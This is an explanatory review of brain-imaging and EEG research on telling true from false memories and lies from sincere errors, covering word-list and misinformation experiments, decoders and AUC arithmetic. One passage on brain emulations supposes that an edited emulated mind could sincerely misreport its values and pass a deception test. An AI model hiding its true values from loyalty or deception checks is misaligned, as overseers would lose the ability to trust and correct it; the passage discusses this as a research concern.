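# Telling true from false memories, and lies from sincere errors, by brain activity

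## False memories, lies and sincere errors, and how brain activity is compared

Since the mid-1990s, cognitive neuroscientists have scanned people's brains while they remember, partly to see whether brain activity can distinguish memories of real events from false memories. A false memory is one that a person believes is real, although the event did not happen or happened differently. Related research looks for brain activity that distinguishes lies from honest answers. Both kinds of research are relevant to people who say something false but believe it.

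Suppose two witnesses tell the police that a white van hit a cyclist, but the van was grey. The first witness remembers that it was grey but lies because his brother owns it. The second also saw a grey van, but she then heard a bystander repeatedly mention a white one, and she now remembers it as white.

Lies and sincere errors differ in how the fact, the speaker's belief and the speaker's statement relate to each other. The two witnesses tell the police the same false sentence. The first believes the truth but says something he believes to be false in order to deceive, which is a lie. The second is making a sincere error, because she believes the false statement she makes.

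Philosophers draw the line in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement doesn't have to be false. In the entry's example, from Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has lied even though his statement is true.

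A deception test looks for signs that a person is saying something they do not believe, so even a perfect one would catch Ibbieta, whose statement was true, and clear the second witness, whose statement was false. It would also clear a speaker who misleads with true statements, like the woman in another of the encyclopedia's examples. When her boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she answers, correctly, that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but does not mention that she had a date with the ex the night before.

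The second witness also doesn't sense that anything is wrong. Marini, Agosta and colleagues (2012) note in *True and False DRM Memories* that memory illusions, unlike deception, often come without any feeling of answering untruthfully. Because she has nothing to hide, any trace of the error in her brain must be a trace of how the memory came about.

### How researchers produce false memories

To study such errors, an experimenter has to know what actually happened, and outside the laboratory this is often unknown. Experimenters therefore stage the original experience and then try to make people misremember it.

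The most common procedure, called Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM), uses word lists. James Deese devised an early version in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott extended it in 1995. Participants hear a list of words that are all related to one missing word. In the version that Marini and colleagues ran, one list included *butter*, *food*, *eat*, *sandwich* and *rye*, and the missing word was *bread*. Participants heard eight lists of fifteen words, at one word every two seconds. After each list, they took a recognition test of eight words: three from the list, four unrelated words, and the missing word. An item like *bread*, which resembles the studied items but was never studied, is called a lure.

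People do more than guess that they heard the lure, the word missing from the list. When a man reads half the list and a woman reads the other half, participants will say which of them spoke the lure.

A second family of procedures supplies misleading information after an event. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (Battista, Lanciano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which has three phases. Participants first see a crime or a car accident on film or in photographs. They then read a narrative or answer questions in which some details have changed, such as a stop sign that has become a yield sign. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event, and many report the yield sign. The misleading information can be a single verb. *An overview of the neuro-cognitive processes* (Straube, 2012) retells a famous experiment in which participants watched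 a film of car accidents. The experimenters asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and another group how fast they were going when they "smashed". When asked a week later, more people in the "smashed" group remembered seeing broken glass.

Battista and colleagues call false memories of this sort "suggestion-induced". They use "spontaneous" for false memories that arise without outside prompting, as with the word lists. The second witness's false memory is suggestion-induced.

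The third approach uses lookalike pictures or shapes. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Memory Distortion*, Schacter and Slotnick (2004) describe their own experiment, in which participants studied abstract shapes that were variations on prototypes they had not seen. The test mixed the studied shapes with unstudied related shapes, including the prototypes, and with unrelated shapes. Abstract shapes suit brain research because they rely mostly on visual processing, so the experimenter knows where in the brain to look for traces of the original experience.

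Event implantation produces false memories much closer to the kind that worry courts. *False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges, 2024) describes the procedure. A relative tells the experimenter about three real events from the participant's childhood, and the experimenter adds an invented one, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. Over several weeks, the experimenter asks the participant to recall all four. About 15% of adults and 25% of children come to remember the invented event in detail, and the figures rise above 35% and 60% when the experimenter also asks them to picture it. Pérez-Mata and Diges knew of no study that had measured brain activity during a memory of this kind. The brain research is therefore based on misremembered words, pictures, shapes and details, and applying its findings to a whole invented episode is an extrapolation.

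### Scoring a recognition test

In an old/new recognition test, the participant sees or hears one item at a time and says whether it was in the study phase. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the item was in the study phase and whether the participant said it was.

| | Participant answers "old" | Participant answers "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Studied item | Hit | Miss |
| Unstudied item (lure or unrelated) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

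People sometimes press the wrong key or guess, so a false alarm alone does not prove a false memory. Researchers therefore subtract the false alarm rate for unrelated items from the rate for lures, and count only the difference as false recognition. In the experiment by Marini and colleagues, participants answered "old" to 90% of the studied words, 84% of the lures and about 1% of the unrelated words, so wrong key presses and guesses account for about one percentage point of the 84% for lures.

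The rows of the table show objective memory status, which is whether the person met the item before, and the columns show subjective memory status, which is whether the person experiences the item as old. Hits and false alarms to lures differ in objective status, but the experience of oldness is roughly the same. Hits and misses differ only in subjective status, since the person met all of these items before. A brain region whose activity follows objective status should therefore show a difference between hits and false alarms, and one whose activity follows subjective status should show a difference between hits and misses. Much confusion can arise when researchers make one comparison but draw a conclusion that requires the other.

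Both comparisons are a little imprecise in practice, because "new" can mean a confident denial or an unsure guess. Some experimenters therefore offer more than two answers. Straube describes a study with four keys, for "definitely old", "unsure if old", "unsure if new" and "definitely new", so that the analysis can separate confident errors from the rest.

### What the machines record

Three recording methods supply nearly all the evidence, and none of them picks up a memory directly.

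Positron emission tomography (PET) maps where blood flow rises by tracking a radioactive tracer in the bloodstream. Its spatial resolution is about 5 millimetres, according to *Applications of fMRI for Brain Mapping* (2013). It is slow because each image adds up the activity across a whole run of test items.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also measures brain activity through blood. A more active brain region uses more oxygen, and local blood flow increases to supply it. Blood that carries oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that does not, so the scanner can detect a change in the ratio of the two, as *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (2025) explains. Each scan produces a three-dimensional grid of small cubes called voxels, with one number per voxel. A voxel a few millimetres across contains thousands of neurons along with blood vessels and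 other tissue, a limitation that *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes before applying the method to artificial networks. The blood response also lags brain activity by several seconds.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage through electrodes on the scalp. The signal comes mostly from the outer layer of the brain and is blurred by the skull, but its timing is accurate to the millisecond. Because the raw recording is noisy, researchers take many stretches of it, align them to the moment an item appears, and average them to get an event-related potential (ERP). Pérez-Mata and Diges write that ERPs give precise information about when the brain responds, while imaging is more informative about where.

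The comparison also depends on whether the test items are presented in blocks or mixed. PET cannot separate the brain activity for items that follow each other closely, so the experimenter has to present the studied words in one block, the lures in another and the unrelated words in a third. The scan of the lure block therefore combines lures the participant mistook for studied words with lures the participant correctly rejected. Event-related fMRI, which came into use in the late 1990s, lets the experimenter mix the items and sort them afterwards by the participant's answer. The analysis can compare hits with false alarms, item by item, only after this sorting.

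### Averages, decoders and the AUC

The older way to analyse such data is to check whether a region is more active, on average, in one condition than in another. The researcher fits a statistical model to each voxel's readings over time and tests whether they rise and fall with the task. Repeating this over many trials and perhaps twenty participants produces a map of the voxels that are more active during, say, hits than during false alarms to lures.

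A decoder works in the other direction. It is a statistical classifier trained to infer a mental state from a pattern of brain activity. The researcher trains it on many labelled trials ("studied" and "lure", for instance) to find the weighting of voxels that best separates them, then tests it on new trials. Patterns can contain information that is lost in averages. If activity in one voxel rises during true memories and activity in its neighbour falls by the same amount, the regional average stays flat, but a decoder can use the two opposite changes.

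A decoder trained to separate "studied" from "unstudied" items is meant to detect whether an item was actually studied, while one trained to separate "old" from "new" answers is meant to detect whether the participant believes it was. Both will use any difference between the two sets of trials, including differences unrelated to memory, such as how long the participant hesitated.

Researchers often report a decoder's success as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the decoder ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a decoder gives three true memories the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false memories the scores 0.5 and 0.3. The true memory scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false memory (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

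An AUC of 0.83 means that, given one true and one false memory, the decoder ranks the two correctly 83% of the time. It does not mean that the decoder is right about 83% of individual memories. A court or a doctor has only one memory of one person to judge, so somebody has to choose a cut-off score to get a verdict. How often a method is right about one memory of one person is called its single-case accuracy, and it depends on the cut-off and on how common false memories are among the cases tested.

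A solid average difference can go with dismal single-case accuracy, and some arithmetic shows how. Suppose activity in some region follows a bell curve for true memories and another of the same width for false ones, with the two centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take *d* = 0.2, a small difference. With a thousand independent trials of each kind, the gap between the averages is about four and a half times its standard error, and nobody would put it down to chance. The AUC is 0.56. With equal numbers of true and false memories and the best possible cut-off, the region's activity gives the right answer about 54% of the time. The published difference would be real, and nearly useless to the police officer with two witnesses in front of her.

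### Where the question has consequences

In some criminal cases, the prosecution's only evidence is one person's memory. Pérez-Mata and Diges describe adults who came to "recover" memories of abuse in suggestive therapy, and children who came to report events that never happened after repeated leading questions. Uncertainty about whether a memory is true also affects patients' treatment, and it arises with patients who confabulate, telling invented memories without intending to deceive. A similar problem could arise with brain emulations, hypothetical computer simulations of particular brains, detailed enough to reproduce those people's minds. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) suggests that changes to emulations' software could help produce trusted motivations, and that psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software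 could then reveal the emulations' loyalties. If those checks include a deception test, it might miss an edited mind that sincerely misreports its own values.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines brain emulation more strictly than the everyday word "simulation" suggests. An emulation must produce the same outputs as the brain by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. An emulation of the second witness should therefore report a white van, because it would find the same trace that she has. No such emulation of a person exists. The report places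 human and mouse work at the proof-of-concept stage, and the largest piece of human brain then imaged finely enough to show individual synapses was about one cubic millimetre.

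## The view that true memories bring back sensory activity

The second witness saw a grey van and then heard a bystander call it white. If remembering revives some of the brain activity of the original experience, a scan taken while she remembers the van might show whether her memory draws on what she saw or what she heard, even though she can't tell herself.

The sensory reactivation hypothesis holds that true memories bring back more activity than false ones in the sensory areas that were active during the original experience. Schacter and Gaesser (2012), in *Neuroimaging of True, False, and Imaginary Memories*, write that most attempts to tell true from false memories by brain imaging started from this hypothesis. Daniel Schacter's laboratory at Harvard ran many of the experiments, so much of the evidence comes from people who helped to develop the hypothesis.

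### From experience to trace and back

Suppose a participant hears *butter* in a list whose missing theme word is *bread*. The sound activates the auditory cortex, along the top of the temporal lobe, while other regions process the word's meaning. The hippocampus and the cortex around it, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, then store links between these patterns of activity, so that one part can later reactivate the rest. When the participant reads *butter* on a screen a few minutes later, the printed word reactivates one part, and the hippocampus and surrounding cortex restore some of the rest, including activity in the auditory cortex, even though the word isn't spoken again. Liang and Preston (2016), in *Medial temporal lobe reinstatement of content-specific details predicts source memory*, attribute this account to the leading theories of memory, and add that accurate restoration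 is thought to help people recollect details, including where a memory came from.

Now the participant reads *bread*. She never heard it in the list, so her auditory cortex has no record of that sound to restore. But every word in the list was related to bread, so she can still recognise the word by its meaning and feel sure about it. Auditory activity should then be weaker than for *butter*, but not necessarily absent, because she may have said *bread* to herself while the list was playing, and silent speech could also leave a faint trace.

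The hypothesis came from people's reports about their memories. Johnson and Raye argued in 1981 that memories of real events contain sensory details that memories of imagined events lack, and several behavioural experiments supported this. In a word-list experiment, Norman and Schacter asked participants what they remembered about each word they had called "old". Participants remembered more about how the words sounded, and about what they had been thinking when they rehearsed them, for studied words than for lures.

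Evidence from outside research on false memories also supports the restoring step. Schacter and Gaesser cite two imaging studies from 2000 in which remembering pictures reactivated some of the visual regions that had been active when participants first saw the pictures, and remembering sounds had a similar effect in auditory regions. Researchers still had to find out whether false memories would involve less of this activity or none.

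### Words heard and words seen

Schacter, Reiman and colleagues (1996) tried to answer this question with PET in *Neuroanatomical Correlates of Veridical and Illusory Recognition Memory*. About a dozen participants, judging by the averaged brain images in the paper, listened to 24 lists of twenty words, each list built around a missing theme word. After a ten-minute break, they had five one-minute scans. In four of these they read twelve printed words and pressed a key for "old" or "new". One scan contained only studied words, one only lures, and two contained unrelated words as controls. In the fifth, participants looked at a cross.

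Participants answered "old" to 68% of the studied words, 58% of the lures and 33% of the controls. Much of the brain activity was similar for studied words and lures. The difference relevant to the hypothesis was in a region on the left side where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which earlier research had linked to holding the sounds of words in memory. Blood flow there was higher during the scan of studied words than during the scan of lures, the matching control scan or the scan with the cross. The lures produced no detectable increase over either of their own comparison scans.

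Participants heard the words when they studied them but read them during the scans, so the extra activity couldn't be a response to sound. Schacter and colleagues also compared the two sets of control words and found no difference in the left temporoparietal region, which makes it unlikely that the studied words just happened to be the kind that activate it.

Even so, the evidence was weak. The direct comparison between studied words and lures gave a z-score of 2.62, just above the cut-off of 2.58, which chance alone would exceed about 1 time in 200 at a single point in the brain. The researchers did not correct for the many points they examined, although they had predicted this region in advance. The block design that PET requires also weakened the evidence. At the rates above, about four or five of the twelve answers in each scan were "new", so the scans compared heard words with unheard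 words, and only roughly compared true memories with false ones.

Event-related fMRI removed that problem, but at first the finding did not replicate. In 1997 Schacter and another group of colleagues used the method to repeat the word-list procedure with studied words and lures mixed together. Schacter and Gaesser report that no region, including the left temporoparietal region, was more active for true than for false recognition.

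A failure like this could mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or that participants had stored too little sensory detail for a scanner to find. Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, favoured the second explanation. In the earlier experiments one voice had read every word, and nobody had asked the participants to remember it. To make the experience richer, they had twelve students watch a video in which a man and a woman took turns reading lists of fourteen words, and told them to remember both the words and who had said them. The test mixed 36 studied words, 36 lures and 36 unrelated words, and participants called 88%, 80% and 12% of them "old", respectively. The analysis included only the studied words and lures that a participant had called "old" and the unrelated words that the participant had called "new", so this time it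 did compare hits with false alarms.

Studied words and lures produced equally strong activity in the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and both produced more than unrelated words. In the left parahippocampal gyrus, a strip of cortex just behind and below the hippocampus, studied words produced more activity than lures, and activity for lures was indistinguishable from activity for unrelated words. Cabeza and colleagues concluded that the hippocampal activity reflects recovered meaning, which studied words and lures share, and that the parahippocampal activity reflects recovered sensory detail, which only studied words have. The anatomy is consistent with this conclusion, because the parahippocampal region receives input directly from sensory and association cortex, whereas the hippocampus gets about two thirds of its input through that region.

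Their account would also explain why people are very confident in false memories yet rate them lower in sensory detail than true ones. This could happen if confidence depends on recovered meaning and the ratings depend on recovered sensory detail.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. Cabeza and colleagues allow that the parahippocampal difference might reflect some other difference between studied words and lures. One possibility is difficulty, since participants took 1.42 seconds on average to recognise studied words and 1.58 to recognise lures. The researchers also used the same scans to find the active regions and to measure the differences within them, which tends to exaggerate the size of an effect. Finally, the parahippocampal gyrus receives rich sensory input but isn't strictly a sensory area, so activity there supports the hypothesis less directly than activity in auditory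 or visual cortex would.

Schacter and Gaesser also cite a 2000 EEG experiment by Fabiani, Stadler and Wessels as evidence for the hypothesis. The experiment relied on the fact that whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right half of the brain, and vice versa. Participants studied words shown to one side, then took a test in which every word appeared in the centre, which favours neither half. Studied words still produced a stronger electrical response on one side, and which side depended on which half of the brain had first received the word. Falsely recognised theme words produced no such asymmetry.

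This design rules out explanations that the scanning studies leave open. Lures may take more effort than studied words, or people may be a little less confident about them, and either could raise or lower brain activity in general. But neither would shift activity from one half of the brain to the other according to where a word had been on a screen. The asymmetry must come from the original experience, which supports the hypothesis.

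Other EEG studies give less support for this view. Pérez-Mata and Diges reviewed the standard ERP components in word-list experiments and found inconsistent results for all of them. One component, a positive voltage over the back of the head from about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, accompanies the recollection of specific details. If those details were sensory, the voltage should be larger when words are in the same form at study and at test. But in one experiment with a printed test, the voltage did not differ detectably between words that had been read at study and words that had been heard.

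### Early and late visual areas

The visual system is a better place to look for a sensory trace than the auditory system, because researchers know more precisely which areas handle which stage of processing. They identify these areas by their Brodmann area (BA) numbers, which come from a standard map of the cortex. BA17, the primary visual cortex, is the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. BA17 and its neighbour BA18 process features such as colour and the orientation of lines. BA19 and BA37 act later and are more involved in recognising whole shapes and objects.

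Slotnick and Schacter's experiment with abstract shapes, published in 2004, used this order. Twelve Harvard undergraduates went through three rounds of study and test. In each round they studied 144 shapes, shown one at a time to the left or right of a central cross. The shapes came in sixteen families of nine, each based on its own prototype. Participants then saw 96 test shapes in the centre of the screen, with equal numbers of studied, related and new ones. They answered "old" to 64% of the studied shapes, 56% of the related shapes and 26% of the new ones.

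Schacter and Gaesser recount that BA17 and BA18, early visual areas that process the fine detail of what is on the screen, were more active when participants correctly recognized shapes they had seen (hits) than when they mistook related shapes for ones they had seen (false alarms). In the later areas, BA19 and BA37, hits and false alarms produced about the same amount of activity.

The behavioural data make this result harder to explain away than the earlier ones. Participants took 2.22 seconds on average for a hit and 2.23 for a false alarm to a related shape, so the extra activity wasn't due to quicker or slower answers. They were about equally sure of their answers to studied and related shapes, and about equally good at saying on which side the shape (or, for a related shape, its family) had appeared. Activity in the first stages of visual processing therefore differed even though the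 two kinds of shape seemed much the same to the participants. The researchers also varied which shapes were studied, related or new from one participant to the next, so the results can't be due to some shapes being more striking than others.

### A trace the person cannot report

Slotnick and Schacter did not interpret the difference in early visual areas as conscious visual memory, with participants seeing the studied shapes again in the mind's eye. If participants had been able to use that difference, they would have rejected most of the related shapes, but they accepted more than half.

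To check, the researchers compared hits with misses. Activity that accompanies conscious recognition should be stronger for hits, while activity that only reflects the earlier encounter should appear for both. One of the two parts of the visual system showed the first pattern, and the other showed the second. The table gives activity relative to new shapes that participants correctly rejected.

| | Studied shape called "old" | Studied shape called "new" | Related shape called "old" |
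|---|---|---|---|
| Early areas (BA17, BA18) | Raised | Raised | Raised, but less than for hits |
| Late areas (BA19, BA37) | Raised | Lower than for hits | Raised about as much as for hits |

Activity in the early areas corresponded to what had happened (objective memory status), while activity in the late areas corresponded to what the person believed (subjective memory status). A second experiment with twelve new participants produced the same split between hits and misses.

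Slotnick and Schacter concluded that the early activity reflected priming. Priming is a change in how the brain processes something, caused by an earlier encounter with it, and the person doesn't have to remember that encounter. For example, someone who has recently read an unusual word will usually read it faster the next time, whether or not she remembers seeing it.

One objection is that the misses may have been weak conscious memories of shapes that seemed slightly familiar, but not familiar enough for an "old" answer. If so, the early activity should have been weaker when participants were sure that a shape was new. The researchers separated sure misses from unsure ones and found similar activity for both. However, only eight participants in one experiment and seven in the other had given enough answers of each kind. Activity was greater for sure misses than for correctly rejected new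 shapes, but the difference was marginal in each experiment and reached the usual standard of significance only when the researchers combined the two. These results seem to weaken the objection but don't rule it out.

In 2006, Slotnick and Schacter tested the priming interpretation more directly by using the same shapes in a task that did not require memory. At both study and test, participants only judged whether the lines inside each shape sloped upwards or downwards. Schacter and Gaesser report that studied shapes again produced more activity than related shapes in BA17 and BA18, but not in BA19 or BA37. The difference in early visual areas therefore appears even when participants are not trying to recognise the shapes.

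Priming usually lowers brain activity, presumably because the second encounter takes less work, but this pattern comes mainly from studies of familiar words and objects. With unfamiliar faces and drawings of novel objects, researchers have found increases. The abstract shapes were also unfamiliar, so priming could have increased activity for them too.

If the interpretation is right, the brain can hold a trace of an event that the person cannot report. If a participant saw a shape but sincerely denies it, no deception test would catch her error, because she believes her answer. Activity in her early visual cortex could still show, at least on average, that she had seen it. For anyone hoping to detect sincere errors, the hypothesis is attractive mainly because this evidence would not depend on what the speaker believes.

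The same interpretation makes the shape experiment a weaker example of *re*activation. The studied shape was back on the screen during the test, so the early visual areas may have been responding to it in an altered way, without restoring any past activity. Earlier studies of memory for pictures used words as cues and found reactivation in late visual areas but not in early ones, as expected if the early effect needs the original image to reappear. To use this effect on the second witness, an investigator would have to show her the grey van again, or something very like it. A positive result would then mean only that she had seen such a van before, perhaps in a newspaper photograph the next morning.

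Slotnick and Schacter left open whether some of the early activity reaches consciousness. Participants accepted studied shapes somewhat more often than related ones (64% versus 56%), and slight conscious access to the difference in early activity could explain this gap.

### False memories with a sensory source of their own

The witness did hear about the white van, whereas the lures in a word list were never presented. Stark, Okado and Loftus (2010) studied this kind of case in *Imaging the reconstruction of true and false memories*. Using the misinformation procedure, they showed participants an event, gave them a misleading spoken account of it, and scanned them while they tried to remember the event. True and false memories produced similar activity overall but differed in the early regions of sensory cortex. According to Pérez-Mata and Diges, memories of details that participants had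 seen were associated with activity in BA17 and BA18, and memories that came from the spoken misinformation were associated with activity in left BA22 and BA42, which are auditory areas.

This changes what the hypothesis predicts, because a false memory can bring back the sensory activity of whatever experience it really came from. For the second witness, that experience was hearing the bystander. Her memory of a white van might therefore come with auditory activity that would be absent if she had actually seen the van as white.

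The difference exists because the experimenters presented the true and false details through different senses. If the bystander had shown the witness a picture of a white van, she would have seen both the true colour and the false one, and comparing activity in visual and auditory cortex could not have distinguished the two memories. Outside the laboratory, people often pick up misleading details through the same sense as the original event, or through several senses at once.

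Imagination raises a similar difficulty, since picturing an object also uses the visual system. In Okado and Stark's *Neural processing associated with true and false memory retrieval*, participants read the names of objects and either saw or imagined a picture of each one. Before the scan, the experimenters encouraged them to lie and say they had seen some of the pictures they had only imagined, which made false memories more common. In the scanner, during the memory test, true memories of pictures produced more activity than false ones in the occipital cortex on both sides, where the visual areas lie, and in the right parahippocampal gyrus. Seeing therefore seems to leave a stronger visual trace than imagining, even when the person later confuses the two.

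Schacter and Gaesser describe a 2009 experiment that found a similar pattern with richer memories. Participants supplied memories from their own lives, each with a person, an object and a place. In the scanner, they recalled some of these events and imagined new ones that recombined the details, such as a person from one memory in a place from another. Visual areas were more strongly associated with remembering than with imagining. But the participants knew which events they were making up, so the experiment did not test false memory.

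### What the group averages leave out

The studies agree more on the general idea than on the location. The difference between true and false memories appeared in a left temporoparietal region in 1996, in the parahippocampal gyrus and left parietal cortex in 2001, and in early visual cortex in 2004. The hypothesis predicts some of this variation, because heard words and seen shapes should leave traces in different places. But this flexibility also lets researchers count activity in almost any region with some sensory role as support. When Kensinger and Schacter compared seen and imagined pictures in 2006, the regions that stood out were in the parietal lobe, and the researchers suggested that activity in one of these regions might reflect the retrieval of visual detail. The left temporoparietal finding did recur in Cabeza and colleagues' data and in a 2008 study by Abe and colleagues. Still,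 *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a review for legal readers, describes the support for the hypothesis as mixed.

One weakness of the founding experiments is that they inferred reactivation from the location of the activity. If an auditory region was active and the participant had earlier heard words, the activity was presumably the sound coming back. A more direct method compares the pattern of activity during the original event with the pattern during the memory test. *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* uses this method to study misinformation.

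Every result here is also an average over many trials and several people. The difference that Slotnick and Schacter found in early visual cortex comes from about 720 hits and 620 false alarms to related shapes across twelve participants. Cabeza and colleagues had about 32 hits and 29 false alarms per participant. Schacter and Gaesser list this averaging among the main limitations of the work, because the signal from a single trial is small compared with the noise. They conclude that the techniques lacked the power to be useful in court, where only one event or a few are in dispute.

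If the noise is independent across trials, averaging *n* trials divides it by √*n*, so thirty trials reduce it by a factor of about 5.5. A laboratory participant can supply thirty trials by recognising thirty different words, but the witness has only one van to remember. Asking her about it thirty times is not equivalent, because repeated questions about the same detail can change the answer, as Pérez-Mata and Diges point out.

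## The view that true and false memories are built from the same material

The second witness never saw a white van, but most of what went into her memory of one is real. She saw a van and heard the word "white", and she may have pictured a white van while she listened. According to the reconstructive view of memory, people remember by putting together a plausible account from whatever they have stored, rather than by replaying the past. They do this in much the same way whether the result is right or wrong. About a century ago, Frederic Bartlett found that people who recall a story repeatedly begin to remember things that were not in it, as Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Shared memories of event details in the human brain are altered*.

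If this view is right, the brain may contain no general marker of truth. A false memory can include real images, meanings and testimony, so a scan for traces of real experience will find some in false memories too. On average, true and false memories look alike in brain scans. *Evidence of memory from brain data* cites a review that calls the overlap between their brain networks "ubiquitous", at least when the false memory shares the gist of what people studied. But two brain states could share nearly all their active regions and still differ in one place that distinguishes them, so the overlap doesn't rule out a marker. Experiments that trace the components of a false memory in brain activity provide better evidence.

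### Pictures that people only imagined

Gonsalves, Reber and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Evidence That Vivid Imagining Can Lead to False Remembering*, scanned eleven volunteers while they read the names of 350 objects, pictured each object and judged its usual size. A photograph of the object appeared two seconds after half of the names, and a blank rectangle appeared after the rest. About twenty minutes later, outside the scanner, the volunteers heard the names again, mixed with 175 new ones, and said whether they had seen a photograph of each object. They said yes to 74% of the objects they had seen, 27% of those they had only imagined and 6% of the new ones.

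The researchers then sorted the scans of imagined objects by the volunteers' later answers. The precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe), the right inferior parietal cortex and the anterior cingulate had been more active when volunteers imagined objects that they later "remembered" seeing. Earlier studies had found activity in these regions when people form mental images. Gonsalves and colleagues concluded that a very vivid mental image leaves a record much like the one a photograph leaves, and that people later mistake one for the other. The names that led to errors also tended to be more concrete words, which are presumably easier to picture.

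When a photograph did follow the name, stronger activity in the precuneus and right inferior parietal cortex predicted that the volunteer would forget the photograph. Gonsalves and colleagues suggest that a strong mental image interfered with storing the real picture. Raised activity in these regions is therefore not in itself a sign of a false memory, because similar activity can also come before ordinary forgetting.

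The interpretation also depends on inferring vividness from the location of the activity, but the same regions are active in tasks that need spatial attention or working memory. The scans also recorded activity as the false memory formed, whereas a police officer meets the witness only afterwards. *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures* describes an experiment in which participants were scanned during recall. In the group as a whole, no region was significantly more active for false memories of pictures. Differences appeared only between seven participants with high imagery scores and nine with low ones, and with groups this small, neither result is strong evidence. However, Okado and Stark found more visual activity for pictures that people had really seen, so imagining something probably doesn't leave all the traces that seeing it does.

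### Words that share a meaning

People who study *bed*, *pillow* and *dream* often also remember *sleep*, a related word that wasn't on the list, known as a lure. In 2016 Chadwick and colleagues tested whether this happens because the brain represents the words in similar ways. They used representational similarity analysis to measure how closely the pattern of activity for each lure matched the patterns for the words in its list. Pérez-Mata and Diges report that greater overlap went with a higher chance of a false memory in only one cluster, located in the left anterior temporal lobe. Many researchers think this region, which includes the temporal pole at its tip, stores meaning in a form that doesn't depend on any one sense. Each person's own pattern of overlap there also helped to predict which lures that person would falsely remember.

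A correlation like this can't show that the overlap causes the errors, but later experiments have intervened by stimulating the brain. Pérez-Mata and Diges describe three studies that passed a weak current through the scalp over the left anterior temporal lobe, and one form of this stimulation substantially reduced false memories. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple interactive memory representations underlie the induction of false memory*, cite experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the same region reduced false memories of words but didn't change true ones.

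This selective effect seems to conflict with the reconstructive view, because interfering with meaning should damage both true and false memories if they have the same ingredients. But behavioural data from Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use meaning for true memories too, and depend on it more when they have stored less about the word itself. Participants rated how similar in meaning the words in each list were. Lures that were closer in meaning to the rest of their list attracted more false memories, whether participants had read the list or heard it. For studied words, closeness in meaning was associated with better memory if participants had heard the list (correlations of 0.40 to 0.57), but there was no reliable relationship if they had read it.

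### Details that came from someone else

The second witness's white van came from misinformation. *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* (2023) tested the effect of misinformation on 57 students, who looked at photographs of eight events, including a phone theft and a case of school bullying. Three hours later they read an account of each event with twelve details changed. For instance, a man who had put a blue candy box into a woman's bag now used a red one. The next day they chose between the original detail, the changed one and a new one. They chose the changed detail 42% of the time and the new one 14%.

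The students were in the scanner at all three stages, so the researchers could check whether earlier patterns of brain activity returned. If a student's activity while answering the question about the candy box resembles her activity from when she saw the box more than her activity from the other 49 photographs of the event, some record of what she saw has presumably come back. The researchers made the same comparison with her activity from when she read about the red box.

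Psychologists had proposed three accounts of how misinformation works. People may never have stored the original detail, or may have lost it before they read the false one; the false detail may overwrite the original; or both may survive and compete. The results favoured the third account. When students falsely remembered a red box, the pattern of activity in the hippocampus resembled both the pattern from seeing the blue box and the pattern from reading about the red one. A trace of the original colour could therefore survive in the hippocampus even when a student sincerely reported the false one.

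The true memories make a marker harder to find. For true memories of details that the account had contradicted, the researchers could detect neither record in the hippocampus. For true memories of details that the account had repeated correctly, both records returned, just as in false memories, and the analysis found no reliable difference between these true memories and the false ones. The return of the pattern from reading therefore seems to have depended on whether the student's answer agreed with what she had read, rather than on whether it was true. The overall level of hippocampal activity did not separate true from false memories either.

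An exploratory search of the whole brain found differences outside the hippocampus. The left angular gyrus, on the outer side of the parietal lobe, carried more of the original record during true memories than during false ones. The posterior cingulate, on the inner side, carried more of the misinformation during false memories. But an investigator could apply this measure to the second witness only with a scan of her brain from the moment of the accident.

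Word lists and misinformation may also produce false memories through separate mechanisms. *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation* cites studies in which people prone to one kind of error were only slightly more prone to the other, or no more prone. Misinformation tests use few items and are not very reliable, which could hide a stronger relationship. If the mechanisms are separate, though, a brain measure that detects one kind of false memory may well miss another.

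### False memories in the visual cortex

These experiments do not rule out the narrower claim that early visual areas respond more to true memories than to false ones. Slotnick and Schacter found this difference in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories* (2004), but Slotnick later worked on experiments that found exceptions.

Karanian and Slotnick (2017), in *False memories for shape activate the lateral occipital complex*, showed fourteen undergraduates abstract shapes, each in its own colour. Some shapes were intact, and the researchers had scrambled the others by moving their pixels at random. At test, participants saw only a coloured disk and said whether the shape in that colour had been intact or scrambled. The disk gave no clue to the shape, so any difference in shape-related activity had to come from memory. The lateral occipital complex, an area at the side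 of the occipital lobe that processes the shapes of objects, was more active when participants wrongly answered "intact" than when they correctly answered "scrambled".

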